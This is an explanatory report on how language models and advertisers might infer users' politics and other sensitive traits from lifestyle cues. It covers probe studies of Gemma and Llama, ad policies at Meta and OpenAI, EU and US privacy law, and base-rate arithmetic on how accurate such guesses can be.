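After six rounds in which the user expressed stereotypically Asian tastes, the probe classed Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

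These conversations can't show whether the models inferred the user's race correctly, because the user had none. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore ran others in which the user first stated an identity and then discussed tastes associated with a different group, so any switch to the second group was an error. Gemma often switched. For white users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, for example, the probe detected the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Llama's inferences mostly matched the stated identity, but it still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

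The distinction matters for politics because even an accurate stereotype, like the one about lattes, is wrong about many individuals. Someone can correct the mistake by stating their politics, but the gender results show that a model may keep applying the stereotype anyway.

The researchers could correct this kind of error by adjusting the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity. For users who had not stated an identity, adjusting them towards "no information" worked much less well, and some answers then mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

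### Exposure and misdirected treatment

A correct guess harms people by identifying politics they never mentioned, and a wrong guess harms them by misjudging their politics. Among the hypothetical 100 liberals and 100 conservatives from the latte survey, an assistant that treats anyone who wants a latte as a liberal would identify 16 liberals and misjudge 9 conservatives. In a town with 100 liberals and 300 conservatives, it would still identify 16 liberals but misjudge 27 conservatives.

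The 16 liberals are at risk of exposure. If the guess is in a saved note, anyone who gets into the account can read it, including an abusive partner, a thief or an employer with access to a work computer. Even if nobody else sees it, these users may get explanations of public questions that lean towards what they already think, without asking for them.

The misjudged conservatives get answers meant for someone else. A slanted explanation of tax policy could be less useful to them, and they have no way of knowing why it is slanted. An earlier study cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues suggests how a wrong guess can affect answers. A model gave longer, more detailed answers to users it took for men than to those it took for women. If a model has also learned people's exaggerated ideas about the parties, it will make these mistakes with too much confidence.

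The errors also differ in how easily users can fix them. ChatGPT users can read, edit and delete their saved memories, but they can't inspect an assumption that exists only in the model's internal numbers. Asking the model about it directly may not reveal it, as the question about race showed.

### What companies allow advertisers to use

Advertising is the most direct commercial use for what a chat reveals. On 16 December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and posts. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The company promises not to use conversations about political views, religion, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads, but the promise does not mention recommended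 posts. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of the change, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* points out that Facebook's privacy policy no longer gives details of the information Meta uses to choose ads.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. They appear only on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who researches recipes and sees ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company uses the current conversation, general location and language for ads. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it also uses past chats,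 memories and reactions to earlier ads.

Reports may differ on how ChatGPT chooses ads because they describe different settings. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that ads are based on the current topic, not on past chats or memories. That matches OpenAI's account of how ads work when personalisation is off. Personalised ads are also initially unavailable in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

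*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026. The November version, *Ad policies* (OpenAI, 2026), bans political ads and keeps all ads out of conversations that involve political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning. A passing reference to an excluded subject doesn't necessarily keep ads out of a conversation. Someone who complains about foreign names for coffee while asking for a recipe could therefore still see an ad, even though the complaint is a better clue to their politics than the coffee. The policy also excludes conversations about weapons and requests for instructions on alcohol use. These exclusions remove some of the stronger lifestyle markers, including imported beer, but their purpose is to protect brands and users from unsuitable placements.

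Both companies' rules restrict political subjects, but they don't rule out ads prompted by a non-political subject that interests one side more than the other. Where liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, a coffee company that advertises to everyone who asks about lattes reaches about 16 liberals for every 9 conservatives, without anyone recording a political view. This hardly matters for selling coffee, but it would matter more if an advertiser combined many such interests to reach one side.

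Two features could make that easier. Advertisers on ChatGPT can supply "context hints", which OpenAI describes as the conversations, topics or keywords where their product may be relevant. They see only total views and clicks, not the chats, but a company that runs a separate ad for each topic, each leading to its own web page, could guess what a visitor had been discussing. Cox (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* that advertisers can also target people by phone number and email address. If this works as it does on other advertising platforms, they can bring a list they compiled elsewhere, and the list itself would not show whether they chose the names by politics. OpenAI's ban on political ads limits what such an advertiser could say to these people, and the company says it is building guardrails against narrow targeting.

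OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids campaigns from using the company's models to decide which voter should receive which message, and refers to a wider restriction on profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes. Campaigns may still use the models to organise and analyse data. The boundary could be hard to enforce, because a request to summarise a list of supporters can look much like a request to sort them.

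### European law on guessed data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The ban also covers religion, ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly in three cases.

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (case C-184/20) that required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not special-category data, but a reader can usually deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The court decided that this was enough for Article 9 of the GDPR to apply.

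In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered Meta's practice of tracking Facebook users on other websites and linking the visits to their accounts (case C-252/21). It ruled that if the visits reveal something that Article 9 of the GDPR protects, the article's ban on processing applies, whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. The court also ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A chat history that mixes recipes with remarks about immigration looks like such a set.

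In a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon (C-21/23), the court held that the customers' order details were health data, even though it was only probable that customers were buying the medicines for themselves.

A company that labels a user "probably conservative" because of their shopping is processing special-category data, even if the user is a liberal. European data protection regulators' joint guidelines on targeting social media users likewise treat a guess about someone's likely vote, based on the pages they visit, as special-category data.

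The law is much less clear when a company stores a coffee order but never infers the customer's politics from it. The court hasn't said how strong the link between the data and the sensitive trait must be. A partner's name or a prescription medicine reveals a good deal about one person, whereas a latte order only raises the chance that someone is liberal from 50% to 64%. If Article 9 applied whenever data shifted the odds a little, it would cover almost every shop's sales records.

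The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to show anyone ads based on profiling with special-category data. Under a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, advertisers may use personal data to target political messages online only if the person supplied the data and explicitly consented to this use. They may not profile people with special-category data at all. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than apply the new rules.

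The EU's AI Act covers only some of these cases. It prohibits systems that deduce a person's political opinions from biometric data such as their face, but not from recipes. Its ban on social scoring covers scores based on inferred or predicted characteristics, as OpenAI explains in its guidance to customers. That ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated part of life.

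### State law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state. California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see the inferences a business holds about them, including those it generated itself. A Californian can find out, for example, whether a retailer has labelled them a likely Republican.

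California also gives people extra control over "sensitive" information, which includes race, religion, health, sexual orientation and union membership, but not political opinions. Virginia and Colorado leave politics off their lists too. Colorado's rules explicitly cover sensitive inferences, so a company generally needs consent to guess a customer's religion from their groceries, but not to guess their party. The two kinds of inference can be hard to separate, because a system may infer a user's race from the music they like and then infer their politics from their race.

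ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy stating that the company doesn't process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The phrase comes from California's privacy act, which exempts businesses from some duties if they don't use sensitive data this way. The clause restricts using sensitive facts to guess other things, but it doesn't mention guessing sensitive facts from other things, such as someone's politics from their coffee.

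## How far the results carry over to real users

The published scores come from people researchers chose to test, who had a political side, left plenty of data and revealed their politics in some way. A company that guesses its users' politics has to work with whatever users it has. The studies also use different measures, so comparing them requires a common scale.

### One scale for the main results

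The table converts the main results to balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, and lists them from lowest to highest.

| Study | What the guesser saw | Political identity and label | Left out | Reported score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | fridge photographs, judged by readers | planned vote, self-reported | households with divided votes | 53% right | 53% |
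| Mutz and Rao | a preferred morning coffee | ideology, self-rated | moderates, people who rarely drink coffee | 16% against 9% | 53.5% |
| Stobaugh and Murthy | public Venmo payments | party, self-reported | independents, people with few public payments | 63% right | 63% |
| Lee and colleagues | Debate.org posts on general topics | party, self-reported | users who named neither main party | F1 0.685 | about 69% |
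| Kurnaz and Hale | tweets without political words | best policy match on a voting-advice site | people who never posted a match | F1 0.70 | about 70% |
| Bertrand and Kamenica | thousands of purchases | ideology, self-rated | people who chose "middle of the road" | low 70s | low 70s |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit comments, after a filter for political text | party, from activity in a partisan forum | everyone outside the two forums | F1 0.72 | about 72% |
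| Kosinski and colleagues | Facebook Likes, including political pages | ideology, from the profile | users whose profile gave neither side | AUC 0.85 | about 77% |
| Conway and Boxell | card payments, including some to political groups | side of the causes a person donated to | non-donors, donors to both sides | 82.4% | 82.4% |

The F1 scores need almost no conversion, because with two equal groups macro F1 is equal to accuracy or slightly below it.

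Converting an AUC requires an assumption about the scores that a model gives people. Suppose the scores of liberals and conservatives form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are *d* apart. If someone draws one person at random from each side, the difference between their scores has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

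AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

The best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, so

balanced accuracy = Φ(*d* / 2)

An AUC of 0.85 gives *d* = 1.47, which implies an accuracy of Φ(0.73), or about 77%. Conway and Boxell published both AUC and accuracy for their card data, so this conversion can be checked. Their AUC of 0.904 for merchants alone implies 82.2% accuracy, and they measured 81.7%. Their AUC of 0.722 for the home county alone implies 66.1%, and they measured 66.0%.

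The 85% score for Facebook Likes is only about five points above the result for shopping, and Likes of political pages may account for the difference. The two highest scores in the table come from data that included openly political items.

### People who belong to neither side

Most of these studies tested predictions only on people who belonged to one of two political sides. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 28% of American adults are liberal, 35% are conservative, and the other 37% are moderate or gave no ideology. Suppose a program with a balanced accuracy of 72%, equally accurate on both sides, labels 1,000 adults in these proportions, and calls half of the remaining 37% liberal and half conservative. About 42% of the people it labels liberal would be liberal, and about 49% of those it labels conservative would be conservative.

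| | Labelled liberal | Labelled conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 280 liberals | 202 | 78 |
| 350 conservatives | 98 | 252 |
| 370 others | 185 | 185 |

The program classifies 454 people correctly, or 45%. Labeling everyone conservative would be correct for 350. Only 42% of the people the program labels liberal are liberal, and only 49% of those it labels conservative are conservative.

Letting the program answer "moderate" would barely help, because it can't tell many moderates from mild liberals or mild conservatives with the same habits. If moderates' scores centre halfway between the two sides and vary as widely as each side's do, the best possible rule gets about 47% right.

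For party, the result depends on whether independents who lean towards a party count as partisans. If only the 54% of adults who identify as Democrats or Republicans count, the same program would have a success rate of 39% across all adults. Including leaners raises the partisan share to 89% and the success rate to 64%, but this optimistically assumes that the program classifies leaners as accurately as committed partisans.

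### Small parties

Supporters of a party with 5% support are harder to identify. Suppose a program correctly identifies 80% of them and correctly rules out 80% of everyone else, which is a balanced accuracy of 80%. Among 1,000 users, it flags 40 of the 50 supporters. It also flags 190 of the 950 other users, so only 17% of the people it flags support the party.

A flag is four times as common among supporters as among others, so it raises the odds that a user is a supporter from 1:19 to 4:19. Flags would be right more often than wrong only if this likelihood ratio exceeded 19.

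The program could get half its flags right by flagging only the people with the highest scores. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would then find about 17 of the 50 supporters and wrongly flag about 17 other people. Someone looking for a few likely supporters might accept that, but the program would miss two-thirds of the supporters.

### The quiet majority

Political identity is also easier to infer for people who announce it. Of the 42,906 people who had debated on Debate.org, Lee and colleagues could test only the 3,511 (8%) who named one of the two main parties. Their Reddit users had commented on the most popular recent posts in a partisan forum and were, on average, well received there. In the conservative forum, 5,734 people had commented on those posts, compared with about 1.1 million subscribers. The researchers acknowledge that such users are more willing than average to signal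 their politics, so the results may not hold for everyone else.

Studies of Twitter users suggest that accuracy depends a lot on how political the users are. Classifiers that identified the party of 91% of politicians did so for only 68% of people who mentioned politics only sometimes, and most accounts had too little political content for anyone to label them.

Studies that recruited people without regard to their politics have had much weaker results. In *Predicting voting behavior using digital trace data*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2021) compared the web browsing and mobile phone use of about 2,000 Germans with how they said they voted, and concluded that online activity doesn't predict votes well. Kirkizh and colleagues had similar trouble predicting Germans' political attitudes. Pankowska (2023) reported that tracking data predicted political orientation about as well as basic demographics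 did, and that combining the two did no better than demographics alone. Her project isn't fully independent of the voting study, because three of that study's researchers helped lead the grants that funded it.

The predictions may be weak as much because the data are coarse as because users reveal little. Pankowska suggests that a better classification of websites and apps might improve the predictions, and Kirkizh and colleagues put left-wing and right-wing newspapers in one category. German voters also choose among several parties, which makes their choice harder to predict than one between two.

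As a rough illustration, suppose a system infers the politics of a fifth of the people who have a political side as accurately as it does for the Reddit partisans, about 80%, and the rest only as accurately as for the Venmo users, 63%. Its overall accuracy would be about 66%. Exposure does the most harm to people who keep their politics to themselves, and the system is least accurate for them.

### Cues that fade

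Bertrand and Kamenica's accuracy held steady from 1994 to 2009, but they trained a new program on each year's survey. A program trained in 1994 would still have relied on alcohol in 2009, when most alcoholic drinks were no longer among the strongest clues. They don't report how well a program trained on one year's survey would do on a later year's, though their data would allow the test.

The television shows that best predicted ideology changed even more. In 2001 they included college football, the Academy Awards and the sitcom *Will & Grace*. In 2009 the top three were all on Fox News. Part of that change is because the survey added cable shows in 2009, so the Fox programmes may have been just as informative before then.

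Shifts in brand preferences can also reverse. After the 2016 election, Democrats on Twitter moved towards brands with Democratic followings. Columbia Business School reports that, in a longer run of the same research, the pattern reversed after Joe Biden won in 2020.

Base rates also change over time. According to Gallup, Republicans led by four points in party affiliation in the last quarter of 2024, counting independents who lean towards a party, and Democrats led by eight points a year later. A system still using the 2024 base rates at that point would have overestimated the chance that a user was Republican, even if every cue had stayed the same.

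### Tesla

For a decade, an electric car was a good sign of a Democratic area. *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Davis, Li and Springel, 2026) shows that from 2012 to 2023, the most Democratic tenth of American counties accounted for about half of new electric vehicle registrations but only 30% of all new vehicle registrations. The pattern hardly weakened, and these counties still had 45% of new electric vehicle registrations in 2023.

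Income explains only a little of the link between Democratic vote share and electric vehicle sales. Each extra percentage point of Democratic votes went with an extra 0.033 percentage points in the electric share of new vehicles. Adjusting for income, population density, gasoline prices and differences between states in each year lowered this to 0.026 points, about four-fifths of the original figure. Ignorance about which cars are electric doesn't explain the link either, since Democrats and Republicans in an online survey were equally good at identifying electric cars from pictures.

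Tesla departed from the pattern after its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and became openly partisan. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, tracked monthly registrations by county from March 2020 to April 2025. Until October 2022, sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. After that, they levelled off in Democratic counties and fell in the most Democratic fifth of counties, while they continued to rise slowly in Republican counties. The researchers estimate that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales, and that sales of other makers' electric and hybrid vehicles were 17% to 22% higher as a result.

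The estimated size of the loss depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. One of the two methods assumes that Democratic counties' taste for Teslas would have kept growing at the same pace as before October 2022. The other uses sales of rival electric and hybrid cars as the comparison and gives a similar answer. The levelling off is visible in the raw registrations.

Opinion of Musk shifted between the parties much more clearly than Tesla sales did. Gillingham and colleagues cite NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. Yet counties that were more Democratic bought more Teslas per registered vehicle throughout the period. Buying a Tesla was therefore still a sign of living in a more Democratic county, though a weaker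 one than before.

Republicans' warmer feelings about Tesla produced few buyers. In March 2025, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025) reported that the brand was quickly gaining popularity among Republicans, but that the liberals, moderates and independents whom Musk was driving away were more likely to consider an electric car, by more than 20 points in some surveys. Republican enthusiasm also faded quickly. Hoffman (2025), in *Consumer perception of Tesla plummets among both Democrats and Republicans*, reported that by July, after Musk had fallen out with Donald Trump, Republicans were 11 points less likely to buy a Tesla than in April.

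Swings of this kind can also reverse. TipRanks, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the proportion of Democrats buying Teslas had earlier fallen by more than 60%, after which the company regained some ground. Ferris (2026) reported in *Republican opposition to EVs may be softening, poll finds* that Republicans' dislike of electric vehicles in general may be easing while Democrats remain angry with Musk. If both continue, electric cars could become a weaker clue to politics, while the choice between a Tesla and another electric car could become a stronger one.

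The latest survey suggests that Musk's politics still affect buyers. In a November 2026 poll of 2,044 owners and prospective buyers of electric vehicles, 43% said that Musk's spending of more than $440 million to help Republicans in that year's midterm elections made them less likely to buy a Tesla, and 15% said it made them more likely (Woo, 2026, *Tesla brand sentiment*). Woo doesn't break the results down by party, so we can't tell from them which party the remaining buyers support.

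Cars also last for years, so someone's Tesla may reflect the politics of the year they bought it. Many owners stay with the brand too. MediaPost's *Consumers Lean Into Hybrid Vehicles, Tesla Regains Top Spot In Brand Loyalty* (2026) puts Tesla's loyalty rate at 63.9%, the highest of any brand.

### What an old or a new model would make of a Tesla

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans bought a Tesla in 2021, and that the figures later changed to 2% and 1.3%. If the parties are equally large, the chance that a new Tesla buyer is a Democrat falls from 75% to 61%. A language model whose training data ended in 2021 would still be right to guess "Democrat" but would be too confident. A model that had learned from early 2025 headlines that Teslas were now Republican cars might guess "Republican" and be wrong 61% of the time. Newer training data can make a guess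 worse when what people say about a brand changes faster than who buys it.

Owning a Tesla, praising one and arguing about Musk are different cues, and a user's opinion of Musk is a much stronger clue to their politics than the car is.

Lee and colleagues' tests can't show how quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and collected the Reddit users' most recent comments that autumn, so the model and the text were close in age. The Debate.org posts were written between 2007 and 2018, so the model was years newer than that text. Researchers could test how models age by giving several generations of them the same recent posts.

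### Other countries

Musk's reputation has affected Tesla abroad too. ntv's *Schlechtes Musk-Image lässt Teslas Marktanteil schrumpfen* ("Musk's bad image is shrinking Tesla's market share", 2026) reports that Tesla lost market share in Germany while demand for electric cars was high. A German may therefore avoid Teslas for the same reason as an American Democrat, but "Democrat" is not a possible answer in Germany, and a German who dislikes Musk could support any of several parties.

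In countries with many parties, a lifestyle cue that suggests whether someone is on the left or right usually won't identify their party. In the Danish study, even complete records of political Likes identified the party in only 61% of cases, though they identified left or right in 90%.

A language model may also apply one country's stereotypes to another. When Llama mistook chat users from Brazil, India, Nigeria or Pakistan for people from outside those four countries, it nearly always placed them in the United States or Britain. If it then guessed the politics of someone it had mistaken for an American, it would rely on the wrong cues and choose from the wrong parties. Lee and colleagues, whose data were all in English and mostly reflect American politics, warn that partisanship and its verbal cues may differ elsewhere.

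### What lifestyle adds to demographics

Knowing someone's age, sex, race, education and income already gives some information about their politics. Kim and Zilinsky (2022) measured how much in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*. They trained a separate model on each American National Election Studies survey from 1952 to 2020, holding back a fifth of the respondents for testing. From those five facts, the models correctly predicted 63.9% of votes between the two main presidential candidates and 63.4% of party affiliations. Accuracy did not rise over the seven decades.

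A longer list that added religion, church attendance, region, type of neighbourhood, work, home ownership and marital status reached about 67% accuracy. These are raw accuracies, so some of the success comes from the base rate.

The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of what shopping could add to demographic facts. Demographic facts alone give 64% accuracy, which corresponds to a gap between the two sides of *d* = 0.72, and shopping alone gives 72%, or *d* = 1.17. If the two sources are independent, the squares of their gaps add up, so the combined gap is √(0.72² + 1.17²) = 1.37, or an accuracy of 75%. If the shopping list already contains everything that the demographic facts reveal, accuracy stays at 72%.

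| Already known | Accuracy | With purchases that repeat all of it | With purchases that repeat none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, education, income | 64% | 72% | 75% |
| The same, plus religion, region and home life | 67% | 72% | 77% |

Purchases would therefore add between 5 and 11 points. The gain is probably nearer the lower end, because sex, race and income can be predicted very well from shopping lists, and adding personal details to the list of merchants in the card data hardly improved the predictions. This estimate is approximate because it combines Bertrand and Kamenica's predictions of ideology with Kim and Zilinsky's predictions of vote and party.

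Some apparent clues to politics are mainly clues to age. *New Poll Finds EV Divide Is More Generational Than Political* (2026), from the electric vehicle industry group ZETA, reports that 75% of Americans under 35 say they are likely to buy or lease an electric vehicle within five years, against 23% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between the parties was 12 points. Someone who asks an assistant about charging an electric car at home therefore reveals much more about their age than about their party.

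### Longer records and more selective guessers

Real systems also have advantages that the studies lacked. Predictions from years of card payments scored about ten points higher than predictions from a survey of recent purchases, though political payments may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o did much better when given all of a Reddit user's general texts than when given only one. A chat assistant with years of conversations could have a longer record than any of these studies used.

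Combining data sources helps if they provide different information. If shopping data that is 72% accurate and non-political posts that are 70% accurate were independent, they would together be about 78% accurate under the bell-curve model. The method also matters: adding films and magazines to television made Bertrand and Kamenica's combined program worse, but improved two of its three component programs, the elastic net and the regression tree. A company with better methods and more training cases might get more out of the same data.

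Models newer than GPT-4o should also infer political identity from text more accurately, because the published scores are unlikely to be the highest possible from the same text.

A real system's most important advantage is that it can act on only the clearest cases instead of guessing everyone's politics. The next table shows what would happen if the 72% program labelled only people with extreme scores. It assumes that the scores of the moderates and others in Gallup's figures are centred between those of the two sides.

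| Liberals and conservatives who get a label | Labels right, if everyone has a side | Labels right among all adults | Adults labelled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 45% | 1,000 |
| The clearest 20% | 91% | 65% | 174 |
| The clearest 10% | 94% | 70% | 85 |
| The clearest 1% | 98% | 81% | 8 |

A system with a million American users could label about 85,000 of them and be right about 59,000. Most of the people it mislabeled would be moderates, so a test on only liberals and conservatives would miss those errors. Correctly inferring the politics of 59,000 people is a serious privacy problem, even though the program is wrong about most people when it has to label everyone.

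Some real classifiers are more accurate on the cases they are most confident about, including Kurnaz and Hale's program for British tweets and GPT-4o. Both were tested on people who leaned to one political side, so the tests don't show how many moderates the classifiers would have labeled confidently.

### Attributes that are easier to guess than politics

Whether politics is harder to guess than other sensitive attributes depends on the data. The table compares balanced accuracies from purchases and opinions with the Facebook results, which are converted from AUC using the bell-curve formula.

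| Attribute | Purchases | Facebook Likes | Opinions in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | almost 100% | 85% | 69% |
| White or non-white (for Likes, white or African American) | 87% | 88% | 75% |
| Liberal or conservative | low 70s | 77% | 81% |

Politics is the hardest of the three to guess from purchases and the easiest to guess from opinions. Bertrand and Kamenica filled in missing opinions from each group's own answers, which probably inflates all three figures in the last column. Because this bias affects every row, it is unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

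Companies make many products for one sex but few or none for one political side. In 2004, 76% of women in the shopping survey reported using lipstick or lip gloss. Even after the researchers removed every item that alone could identify a person's sex more than 75% of the time, the remaining items identified it almost perfectly. Income limits what people can buy, so a shopping list also reveals whether a household is rich or poor. Race is associated with particular media as well as with income. *Ebony*, *Jet* and *Essence* were the magazines that best indicated race in every year studied. The television programme that best indicated politics in 2009, the Fox News show *The O'Reilly Factor*, identified ideology only 57% of the time.

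The results also depend on the type of record. In a separate panel of households that scanned their shopping, only 21% of women had bought lipstick in 2004, and, unlike the survey answers, purchases did not identify sex perfectly. The survey asked about anything people bought, used or owned, which is closer to what users mention to an assistant.

When an attribute is rare, a program that scores well can still be wrong about most of the people it labels as having it. The AUC of 0.88 for telling gay men from heterosexual men by their Likes corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 80%. If 5% of the men on a site are gay, a program with 80% accuracy for both groups would be wrong about roughly five of every six men it labelled gay.
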